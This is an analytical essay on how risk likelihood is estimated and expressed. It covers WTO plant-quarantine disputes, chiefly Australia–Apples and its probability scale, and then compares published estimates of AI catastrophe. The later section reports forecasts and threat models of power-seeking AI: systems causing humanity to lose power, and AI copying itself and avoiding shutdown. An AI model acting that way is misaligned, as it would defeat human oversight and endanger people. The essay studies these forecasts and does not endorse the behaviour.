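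Adding the consequences to the same total causes a similar problem, because a pest that would do severe damage gets points for it even if it cannot arrive. Australian officials made much the same mistake in their 1996 salmon report, though in words rather than scores.

The manual drew on international guidelines for pest risk analysis, and a checklist like this could have alerted Japan to the steps it had missed. But officials can fill in every box without learning anything about the pest. In So's view, the case confirmed that governments have a duty to explain their assessments logically and on a scientific basis. The comparison with Australia supports this. Australia gave reasons that a reader could check for its rating of the salmon parasite *Parvicapsula*, while Costa Rica usually gave no checkable reasons for a 3 in its table.

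The panel found that Costa Rica had breached its duties to base its measures on a risk assessment and on sufficient scientific evidence, according to the WTO's text of the conclusions. It found that Costa Rica had also discriminated by treating imported avocados more strictly than domestic ones that were likely to carry the viroid. But Mexico failed to prove that the conditions restricted trade more than Costa Rica's level of protection required, so Costa Rica could have tried to defend similar conditions with a better assessment. Neither side appealed, and FreshPlaza's *Mexican avocados* reported that Costa Rica later lifted the restriction.

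### Panama and the European Union

Costa Rica also brought a dispute against Panama. On 5 December 2024 a panel found that all four restrictions before it breached the SPS Agreement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Panama Restrictions on Costa Rican Ag Violates WTO Rules, Dispute Panel Says* (2024). The restrictions covered strawberries, pineapples, bananas and plantains, and dairy and meat products. The table of contents of the panel's report, the WTO's *Panama*, lists the dangers at issue as the pesticide oxamyl, the pink hibiscus mealybug, and a fungus that kills banana plants. The dispute therefore involved both halves of the definition of risk assessment.

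Panama mainly defended the fruit restrictions as provisional, arguing that Costa Rica had not supplied enough scientific evidence. The panel rejected this defence and found that the measures were not based on scientific principles and that Panama maintained them "without sufficient scientific evidence", according to The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024). Panama's argument was weak anyway, because gaps in one exporter's submissions do not show that the available science is insufficient for an assessment. Without the provisional defence, Panama needed proper risk assessments for the fruit. The claims about dairy and meat mostly concerned approval procedures and discrimination.

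The ruling has had little effect. Panama appealed on 24 January 2025 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is not functioning (WTO, 2025). USTR's *Measures concerning the importation of certain products from Costa Rica* still lists the dispute as pending. DairyNews.today's *Dairy Trade Conflict Between Panama and Costa Rica Awaits WTO Decision* reports that Panama kept its restrictions on dairy and meat after the appeal and defended them on grounds of "sanitary sovereignty" and commercial reciprocity, though reciprocity has no bearing on food safety.

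Two complaints by South Africa against the European Union could produce the next important ruling on pathways. One concerns the false codling moth, whose larvae feed inside fruit, and the other citrus black spot, a fungal disease. South Africa requested consultations in the moth dispute in July 2022, according to its panel request, the WTO's *European Union* (2024). The South African Government's *South Africa’s cases against EU citrus measures move forward at WTO* (2024) reports that the EU did not accept the initial panel requests in June 2024, but that the Dispute Settlement Body approved both panels on 26 July. Neither case appears to have a ruling yet.

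The complaint about black spot raises much the same question as the apples case, which is whether fruit that people buy to eat can infect trees. The EU takes about 40% of South Africa's citrus exports, and according to Daily Maverick (2025), complying with the additional restrictions has cost growers almost 4 billion rand a year since 2023.

### Who benefits from specificity?

Requiring evidence about a particular product and route can favour the exporter. Farmers and scientists in the exporting country live with the pest and usually know more about it. Japan made this point about American knowledge of fire blight, but the panel did not think an exporter's greater expertise should automatically change the burden of proof. Researchers may also never have studied the route that worries the importer. In the fire blight case, they had rarely used immature apples in experiments, though these were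 the most likely to be infected. Each extra link that officials describe also gives the exporter another claim to challenge.

*Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* argues that how strictly tribunals review a risk assessment should depend on the nature of the risk, because the limits of science-based assessment differ from one setting to another. That approach would help an importer facing a new pest, but it would have helped Japan less, because the panel had evidence from some 200 years of study and practical experience of fire blight.

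Without the requirement, though, any general danger would justify a ban on any product. Fire blight is a serious disease, and Japan's A grade would have supported a ban on apples just as much as one on nursery plants. It would also have supported a ban on used fruit crates, although the bacterium is unlikely to survive on them. A government that wanted to protect its growers would only have to point to a destructive pest abroad.

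The requirement also applies to measures that are not protectionist. Neven and Weiler, in *Japan*, emphasize that the SPS Agreement disciplines measures that reduce risk even where there is no discrimination or protectionism. *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement* describes science as the scale on which the treaty balances a government's freedom to protect health with the need to prevent the misuse of health rules. A general fact about fire blight cannot settle that balance for apples, because it applies equally to every product.

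The requirement is also less demanding than it may appear. The panel in the apples case recognized that scientists would struggle to reproduce every possible pathway in an experiment, and it did not rule out indirect evidence. Many of the links are also inside the importing country, which can study them more easily than the exporter can. Costa Rica did not need Mexico's help to ask households and growers how often they planted avocado stones, or to check whether stones sprouted on its rubbish dumps, and even rough answers would have given the panel something to review.

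If a pest has only just appeared, neither country may know much about how it travels. A government relying on a provisional measure under Article 5.7 could at least use a list of the links in the pathway to decide what its scientists should study first.

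## Stating likelihood in words or in numbers

After tracing a pathway, assessors have to state how likely each link is. WTO law lets them do this in words or in numbers. Many quarantine agencies combine the two in a scale that gives each word a range of probabilities. Australia's scale helped to decide Australia–Apples (2010), a dispute over apples from New Zealand, because the tribunals found its range for "negligible" too high.

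### What speaks for words and for numbers

Assessors need little data to describe likelihood in words, and words can also explain why an estimate is uncertain. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) considers verbal description essential for this purpose when nobody can quantify the uncertainty. For example, a verbal description can include the fact that surveyors sampled only commercial orchards, which a percentage would not convey.

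People attach very different probabilities to the same word. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies and found that people took "rare" to mean a risk of about 10% on average, with wide variation. European guidance on medicines defines a "rare" side effect as one that affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Institutions also define the same word differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to EFSA, 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% to NATO.

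Specialists have the same difficulty. MacLeod and Pietravalle (2017), in *Communicating risk*, asked participants at an international workshop on plant pests to give each expression a minimum and maximum score between 0 and 100. The expressions of probability fell into only three clusters, so a long list of undefined words may convey fewer distinctions than its users intend.

Numbers avoid this ambiguity. Assessors can multiply the numbers for each link in a pathway, and a reader can see exactly where two estimates differ. EFSA's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* (2018) tells assessors to use quantitative terms as far as the science allows. But assessors then have to supply a number for every link, including links that nobody has studied, and a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it was measured or guessed.

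Attaching a range to each word is a reasonable compromise, but an agency that does this should print the range every time it uses the word, because a table at the front of a report does not do enough. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments in which readers often interpreted the terms in the IPCC's scale differently from the official ranges, and sometimes reversed their order. Showing readers the table helped only slightly. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested several formats on 924 people and found a substantial improvement only when the range appeared in brackets beside the word.

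### Australia's scale and matrix

Biosecurity Australia, the agency that analysed the New Zealand apples, used six words. The WTO's report on the appeal reproduces the scale.

| Likelihood | Description of the event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very likely to occur | 0.7 to 1 |
| Moderate | Occurs with an even probability | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Low | Unlikely to occur | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Very low | Very unlikely to occur | 0.001 to 0.05 |
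| Extremely low | Extremely unlikely to occur | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| Negligible | Almost certainly would not occur | 0 to 0.000001 |

Assessors who rate each step only in words need a rule for combining the ratings. *Categorically Uncertain* (MacLeod, 2025), a talk on how pest assessors use rating scales, describes the Australian method. Assessors rate the likelihood of importation, distribution, establishment and spread, then use a table to combine the ratings one at a time into a single likelihood. The table follows the logic of multiplying probabilities. For example, the range for "moderate" has a midpoint of 0.5, so two "moderate" steps give 0.25, which is "low".

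Combining words in this way loses information, because the assessor rounds the result to a word each time. Two "high" steps with a probability of 0.85 each have a combined probability of 0.72, which is still "high". A table based on this arithmetic will rate any chain of "high" steps as "high", however long. But the probability of five such steps is 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, which is "moderate".

Biosecurity Australia avoided this problem in its apple assessment by working in numbers until it had an overall probability, which it then converted into a word. It used a matrix to combine that word with a rating of the consequences.

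| Likelihood | Negligible consequences | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negligible risk | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible risk | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
| Low | Negligible risk | Negligible | Very low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Very low | Negligible risk | Negligible | Negligible | Very low | Low | Moderate |
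| Extremely low | Negligible risk | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Very low | Low |
| Negligible | Negligible risk | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Very low |

Australia's declared level of protection was to reduce risk "to a very low level, but not to zero". Australia therefore accepted "negligible" and "very low" risks and required precautions for anything higher. The matrix avoids the main fault of Costa Rica's avocado scores because a pest with almost no chance of arriving cannot get a high rating.

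### The analysis of New Zealand's apples

Australia banned New Zealand apples in 1921, two years after fire blight appeared in Auckland, and refused requests in 1986, 1989 and 1995 to reopen the market. New Zealand asked again in January 1999. Biosecurity Australia published its final analysis in November 2006. It covered fire blight, a fungus called European canker, and the apple leafcurling midge, a small fly whose larvae feed on apple leaves.

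In its written argument on appeal, New Zealand (2010) traced the partly numerical method to a recommendation by an Australian Senate inquiry in 2001. It also pointed out that the team of assessors included the owner of an Australian apple business. New Zealand was arguing its own case, but these facts are relevant to how far the numbers can be trusted.

For fire blight, the assessors divided the journey from orchard to Australian port into eight steps. An apple could pick up the bacterium at some steps and lose it at others, so they combined the steps into ten scenarios and added the probabilities. They concluded that 3.9% of imported apples would carry the bacterium. They then considered where the apples would go, pairing five kinds of handler or consumer with four groups of susceptible plants. For each of the 20 pairs, they estimated how often apples would end up close enough to a plant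 and how likely the bacterium was to transfer from a single apple.

The estimate of transfer caused the most trouble. For all 20 combinations, the assessors gave it the lowest range on their scale, zero to one in a million. They also used a uniform distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally probable. They explained in their report that they used this distribution where they lacked the information to choose a most likely value.

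A computer program repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and combined them with the estimates for establishment and spread and an expected trade of 150 million apples a year. According to Schropp (2012), in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*, the resulting annual probability of an outbreak lay between 0.0087 and 0.18, with a median of 0.044, or about one outbreak in 22 years. The assessors rated this likelihood "very low" and the consequences "high", which made the risk "low", one grade above what Australia accepted. Australia therefore required exporters to use orchards without symptoms of fire blight and to disinfect the fruit, among other conditions. New Zealand found the conditions too costly, so it did not export apples to Australia.

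### What the tribunals decided

The panel rejected much of the analysis on ordinary scientific grounds. It found that the evidence did not support the assessors' estimates for four of the eight steps before arrival. For example, they had assumed that every New Zealand orchard supplying apples would have the bacterium.

New Zealand also objected to the method's upper limit of one in a million for "negligible" events, its uniform distribution, and its forecast of 150 million apples, which New Zealand considered too high. The panel agreed about the limit and the distribution but not about the forecast. Raja (2010) reports in *Australian ban on New Zealand apples ruled WTO-illegal* that the panel thought these two faults turned "the remotest of possibilities" into events that happened with some frequency.

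One step in the assessment shows how a verbal rating could be right while the number attached to it was wrong. The panel accepted the assessors' conclusion that clean apples had a negligible chance of picking up the bacterium between packing and arrival in Australia. But the numerical range the assessors had attached to "negligible" implied that this would happen to 72 apples a year, which is hard to reconcile with saying that it will almost certainly not occur. New Zealand quoted the figure of 72 from Australia's own argument.

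The mismatch arose because a probability needs a unit, such as a year or an apple. A one-in-a-million chance of an outbreak in a given year is small, but a one-in-a-million chance per apple can produce many events in a trade of 150 million apples. Biosecurity Australia had taken its scale from its 2001 draft guidelines, which it had not written specifically for apples, and it never explained why the ranges suited a product traded in such large numbers.

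On appeal, Australia argued that a tribunal should ask only whether each estimate fell within a range that scientists could consider legitimate. The Appellate Body rejected this because that lenient test applies only to the underlying science. It treated expert judgment as part of the assessors' reasoning, which a panel may examine more closely. Assessors may use judgment where data are scarce if they explain how they reached it, but Australia had sometimes relied on judgment even where evidence was available.

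The Appellate Body also held that the match between words and numbers is fundamental to an assessment of this kind, because an error in the scale carries through to the final rating. It considered the inflated range for "negligible" events enough by itself to find Australia in breach. It objected to uniform distributions only when they were used with this range for events that would almost certainly not happen. Dr Schrader, one of the panel's advisers on risk assessment, had called such distributions useful where uncertainty is high.

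Two parts of this reasoning are weaker. The Appellate Body inferred from Australia's use of numbers that Australia had some confidence in the evidence, but if New Zealand's account is right, Australia used numbers because senators had asked for them. The Appellate Body also dealt rather quickly with the evidence of Dr Deckers, a fire blight specialist. He had told the panel that a chance of transfer between zero and one in a million was "very low" and therefore "true", which the Appellate Body read as consistent with his earlier view that the chance was "rather small". But he may have mistakenly thought one in a million was small because he had not multiplied it by the number of apples.

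Australia lost the appeal, except that the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that milder measures would have been enough. The Appellate Body could not itself decide whether they would have been. Within about six months, Australia had drafted a new review, which concluded that New Zealand's standard commercial practices reduced the risk from all three pests to an acceptable level. In 2011, Australians could buy New Zealand apples for the first time in ninety years (Lewis, 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*).

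### How much the distribution mattered

The panel suggested a triangular distribution as an alternative to the uniform one. This has a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, and its mean is the average of the three. With a minimum and a most likely value of zero and a maximum of one in a million, the mean is

(0 + 0 + 0.000001) / 3 ≈ 3.3 in 10 million.

The mean of the uniform distribution is the midpoint of the range, 5 in 10 million. Powell (2013), in *How to Model a Negligible Probability*, points out that the panel noted this midpoint but did not consider the mean of the triangular distribution. Powell argues that if the triangular distribution is the right correction, the bias the panel found was modest.

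Suppose 100 million apples reach a step at which an event might happen to each of them. The table gives the expected number of events under different assumptions.

| Assumed chance for each apple | Mean | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to one in a million | 5 in 10 million | 50 |
| Triangular, 0 to one in a million, most likely 0 | 3.3 in 10 million | 33 |
| Uniform, 0 to one in 100 million | 5 in a billion | 0.5 |
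| Triangular, 0 to one in 100 million, most likely 0 | 3.3 in a billion | 0.33 |
| Exactly one in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1 |

Changing the shape of the distribution reduces the expected number by a third, while lowering its upper limit a hundredfold reduces the expected number a hundredfold. If the true chance is one in a billion, the uniform distribution overstates it by a factor of 500 and the panel's alternative by a factor of about 330.

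These are not numbers of outbreaks. Australia stressed that only a fraction of the apples would carry the bacterium and end up near a suitable plant. If 3.9% of the 100 million apples carried it, the first two rows would give about 2 and 1.3 transfers, even if all of those apples landed beside a plant. But the ratios between the rows would stay the same.

The triangular distribution makes so little difference because most of its values are still large. Dr Sgrillo, another of the panel's advisers on risk assessment, observed that 90% of the values drawn from the uniform distribution would lie between one in ten million and one in a million. For the triangular distribution, the share above one-tenth of the maximum is (1 − 0.1)², or 81%, and only about 0.2% of values would fall below one in a billion. An assessor who chooses either distribution for lack of information is therefore still making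 the strong claim that the chance is probably close to the upper limit.

By the same rough arithmetic, if the annual probability of an outbreak falls in proportion to the chance of transfer, the triangular distribution would have reduced Australia's median from 0.044 to about 0.029. That is still "very low" on Australia's scale, so the risk would have remained "low" and the apples would still have needed special precautions. New Zealand calculated that an upper limit of one in 100 million for the chance of transfer would have meant one outbreak in about 2,220 years instead of one in 22. The likelihood would then have been "extremely low" and the risk acceptable.

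Powell's point therefore weakens the panel's criticism of the distribution, but not its criticism of the upper limit. The panel did not say what the limit should have been, and nobody had shown that the true chance was one in a billion or any other figure. Australia's fault was failing to justify a limit on which its whole conclusion depended.

### The fire blight outbreak model

A published model gives much lower figures. *Spread of Erwinia amylovora via commercial apple fruit* (2008), a summary by the European plant protection organization (EPPO), describes how Roberts and Sawyer estimated the risk of starting an outbreak in a disease-free area. Their results ranged from one outbreak in 5,217 years to one in 753,144, depending on the amount of disease in the orchards and whether the importing country took precautions.

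Even the most frequent of these outbreaks would be more than 200 times rarer than the one in 22 years that Australia predicted. The comparison is rough because the size of the trade affects both figures, but it suggests that the inputs mattered far more than the choice between a uniform and a triangular distribution, which changes the result by a factor of 1.5.

The model's outbreak frequencies range from one in 5,217 years, an annual probability of about 0.0002, to one in 753,144 years, or about 0.0000013. These differ by a factor of about 144, but both are "extremely low" on Australia's scale. If the consequences are "high", both produce a "very low" risk, which Australia would have accepted. A government can sometimes make a decision without settling a large scientific disagreement, if every serious estimate leads to the same choice.

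Roberts and Sawyer faced the same difficulty as Australia. Their review found no documented pathway by which bacteria on fruit could infect a plant, so any probability for that link has to be an assumption or an upper bound. The final digits of "753,144" come from the calculation, and nobody has observed apple imports for long enough to check even the first digit.

### Should tribunals review these choices?

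Schropp, an economist at a law firm, thinks the tribunals examined too much. He argues that some choices in a risk assessment are unavoidably subjective, so a panel that rejects them merely substitutes its own preferences for the government's. He would leave several to governments, including whether to use words or numbers, which kinds of damage to count, how to weigh them against each other, and how finely to divide the chain of events.

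Schropp argues that the consequences, which include lost harvests, damaged gardens and harm to native plants, have no common unit, and that no scientific method can establish how much each should count. He also considers it safe to assume that nobody had studied how often New Zealand apples would end up near susceptible plants through each kind of handler and consumer. Biosecurity Australia had to fill that gap with judgment, and a panel in Geneva had no better information.

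He is right about how to weigh different kinds of damage, and probably right that a government should decide whether to use numbers at all. The level of detail is less clearly a matter of taste, and a panel can fairly ask about it, because it can change the result. If assessors divide "garden plants" into two groups and give each the same lowest range that they had given the whole, they double their estimate of that part of the risk without learning anything new about it.

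The upper limit of one in a million was partly subjective too, since no experiment had measured the chance of transfer. But Australia had defined "negligible" as almost certain not to occur, and the best defence of the ruling is that a panel can check whether a number fits that definition without taking a side on fire blight. A ruling that the limit had to be one in 100 million would have been much harder to defend.

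Schropp recommends that assessors explain their choices and, where they have no sound basis for probabilities, use methods such as sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to see how far the result moves. Biosecurity Australia could have followed this advice by reporting the result for upper limits of one in a million, one in ten million and one in 100 million. On New Zealand's arithmetic, the apples would have needed special precautions under the first two limits but not the third. The government could then have explained why it preferred the cautious assumption, and readers would have known how much the result depended on it.

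### Choosing more than one word

Ordinary rating schemes make it hard to report this kind of doubt, because the assessor has to choose one rating and a reader cannot tell whether a "low" is a confident judgment or a guess. MacLeod, who works at Britain's environment department, points out that assessors often lack the data to be sure which rating is right.

He recommends letting assessors divide their belief among several ratings. In one of his examples, a study finds a pest in 0.03% of shipments, which falls in the "low" range of 0.01% to 0.1%. If the researchers tested only a few sites, an assessor might put 50% on "low" and 25% on each of the ratings beside it. If a second study finds 0.2%, which is "medium", the assessor might divide the belief equally between "low" and "medium", or split it 70 to 30 in favour of the larger and better study. A Bayesian belief network then combines these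 judgments along the pathway and produces a probability for each final rating.

The method also lets officials compare precautions. For example, they can run the assessment without a seed treatment, then again with it, and see how far the probabilities move towards the lower ratings. This would help provide the kind of comparison that Australia's 1996 salmon report lacked.

MacLeod accepts that the inputs remain subjective, though no more so than in other schemes that use categories. The advantage is that a critic can see the doubt and argue about it. But the method does not fix a poorly designed scale. If the lowest category runs from zero to one in a million, an assessor who thinks the true chance is one in a billion cannot express that view by spreading belief over the categories above it.

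### Faults to look for in a scale

An assessment that states likelihood in words should define them. Defining "low" as "unlikely" only replaces one vague word with another, so the scale needs a range and a unit, such as per apple, per shipment or per year. The meanings of the words also vary between schemes. In MacLeod's example, "high" means that between 1% and 10% of shipments contain the pest, while on Australia's scale a probability of 3% is "very low".

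Another fault is that some ranges are very wide. Australia's "extremely low" covers a thousandfold difference, so an outbreak expected once in 2,000 years gets the same rating as one expected once in 500,000. The matrix can also give very different estimates the same risk rating. For the leafcurling midge, Biosecurity Australia used two estimates of how many apples would be infested, 4.1% and 0.13%. The first led to a "high" likelihood and the second to a "moderate" one, but the matrix rated the risk "low" for both. In other cases, a small change in probability can change the risk rating. When consequences are "high", an annual probability just below 0.05 makes the risk "low" and one just above it makes the risk "moderate". Australia's range for fire blight, from 0.0087 to 0.18, included values both below and above 0.05.

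False precision is easiest to see in figures such as 753,144 years, or the 39.63 points that Costa Rica gave Mexican avocados. Rounding these figures would make them less misleading but no better supported. False precision is harder to notice when the final answer is a word. For example, Biosecurity Australia rated the risk of fire blight "low" based on a simulation whose result depended heavily on an unexplained limit of one in a million.

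## How far estimates of AI catastrophe agree and what they rest on

Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Most are numbers, so they avoid the ambiguity of a word such as "low". But a number can also mislead if it has no suitable unit, as Australia's assessment of the risk from importing New Zealand apples showed. Many estimates of AI catastrophe don't even clearly specify the event or date they refer to.

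The best-known estimates come from individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, as well as 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers the probability effectively zero. Some such estimates refer to human extinction, others include any permanent loss of human control, and many do not specify a period. Surveys are easier to compare because the participants answer a set question.

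### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period through late 2030.

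On average, they gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by then if companies and governments added no new safeguards. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10%. If companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A wave of cyberattacks that killed nobody could meet the damage threshold, which is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe and that experts may have had different harms in mind. They give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% figure, but this describes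 uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so the true risk could easily lie outside it.

According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. That is hard to dispute if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less obvious if it is a financial loss of $100 billion.

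A second panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), has 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its organizers asked about a much worse outcome, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depended on how fast AI improves.

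| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Neither column is a forecast, because a forecast would also have to account for how likely each scenario is.

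### Disagreements that come from the question

The two panels' estimates are hard to compare because they used different thresholds for a catastrophe. One panel, using a threshold of a million deaths, put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5%. The other put the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less, but its threshold was the death of a tenth of the world's population. That is about 800 million people, or about 800 times the first panel's threshold.

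The second panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods) gave it 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. The experts' answers therefore imply a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). Multiplying medians is crude, and 50 deaths is a low threshold, but the result is in the same range as many of the first panel's answers. Most of the apparent disagreement between the panels came from how catastrophe was defined.

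Assumptions about safeguards can have the same effect. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 20% without new controls on AI and 1% with them. The first is 95% confident that governments will adopt the controls, so their overall estimate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. The second sees only a 10% chance of controls and arrives at about 18%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about what governments will do. The first forecaster's 2% is not a reason to reject controls, because it assumes that governments will probably adopt them. Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about the risk with and without further safeguards, much as a quarantine assessment must evaluate likelihood under each available precaution.

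Question wording also affected the answers in the largest earlier survey. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. Each was randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for such an outcome from AI advances at any time, 5% for one within 100 years, and 10% for one caused by people's inability to control AI. The 10% figure is inconsistent with the 5% figure for any time, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome and so cannot be more probable than all the ways combined.

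The choice of average also matters, since a journalist could accurately report either the median or the mean. For the first of these questions, the median was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more willing to take part. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but the matching median also suggests that the 5% does not rest on much study.

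Estimates can depend more on who answers than on the exact wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, using a slightly altered version of the first question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the AI researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

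Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only about 3% of several thousand researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. The most common answer, at about 11%, was deliberate malicious use. These answers do not contradict the probability surveys, because researchers can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

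The largest known effect of question format comes from an experiment with members of the public. Some participants saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts notes that nobody seems to have repeated this experiment, and that it is unclear which format produces better answers. It also doubts that researchers who say 5% mean a tiny fraction of 1%, since they could easily have entered 0% or 1%. That doubt is reasonable, but anyone who uses a survey of the public on this subject should be very cautious until somebody repeats the experiment.

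### Disagreements that remain

People also disagree when they answer the same question under the same conditions. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a tournament on threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts could see each other's arguments and had incentives to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

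The AI experts disagreed even more. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, which is about 48 times as high. Asking only people who know the technology well would therefore not have produced an agreed estimate.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why people disagreed about the risk. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the debate.

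Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also gave similar odds that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, while the sceptics expected this in about 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In 2026, forecasters still disagreed about society's response. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

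Part of the gap was about timing. When the participants considered the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, including very low human well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Someone who considers AI catastrophe very unlikely this century may therefore still consider it a serious long-term danger.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. This is an average over the possible answers, so an answer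 that a participant thought very unlikely could change their estimate much more.

These differences rested on different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases where a more intelligent species drove others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The study cannot show how common each outlook is, because it had only 22 participants and recruited the concerned group through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement. But it does suggest that more discussion alone will not bring the estimates together.

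Field offers the simpler explanation that sceptics know less about AI safety research. In a survey of 111 AI experts, one group tended to see future AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent. The first group was less familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, including their own survival. Overall, 63% of the experts had at most heard of this idea.

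Familiarity probably explains some of the disagreement, but the survey cannot show how much, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to study its dangers. Only about ten respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Familiarity also does not easily explain the views of the sceptics in the 2023 debate, who spent a median of 80 hours on the project and barely changed their estimates.

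### Carlsmith's six steps

Some researchers divide an estimate into steps to make it easier to examine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which considers whether AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes will cause a catastrophe by 2070. Each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, as with the links in a quarantine pathway.

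The table gives Carlsmith's figures alongside two illustrative sets of inputs, one for a sceptic and one for a pessimist.

| Step | Carlsmith | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 80% |
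| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 99% |
| **All six steps** | **5.1%** | **0.086%** | **49%** |

Carlsmith's total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

The sceptic gives every step a probability of at least 10%, yet reaches an overall estimate of less than one in a thousand. The pessimist's overall estimate is about 560 times as high, although their inputs differ by an average factor of only about 2.9 per step. If one person's estimate were twice the other's at each of six steps, their overall estimates would differ by a factor of 64.

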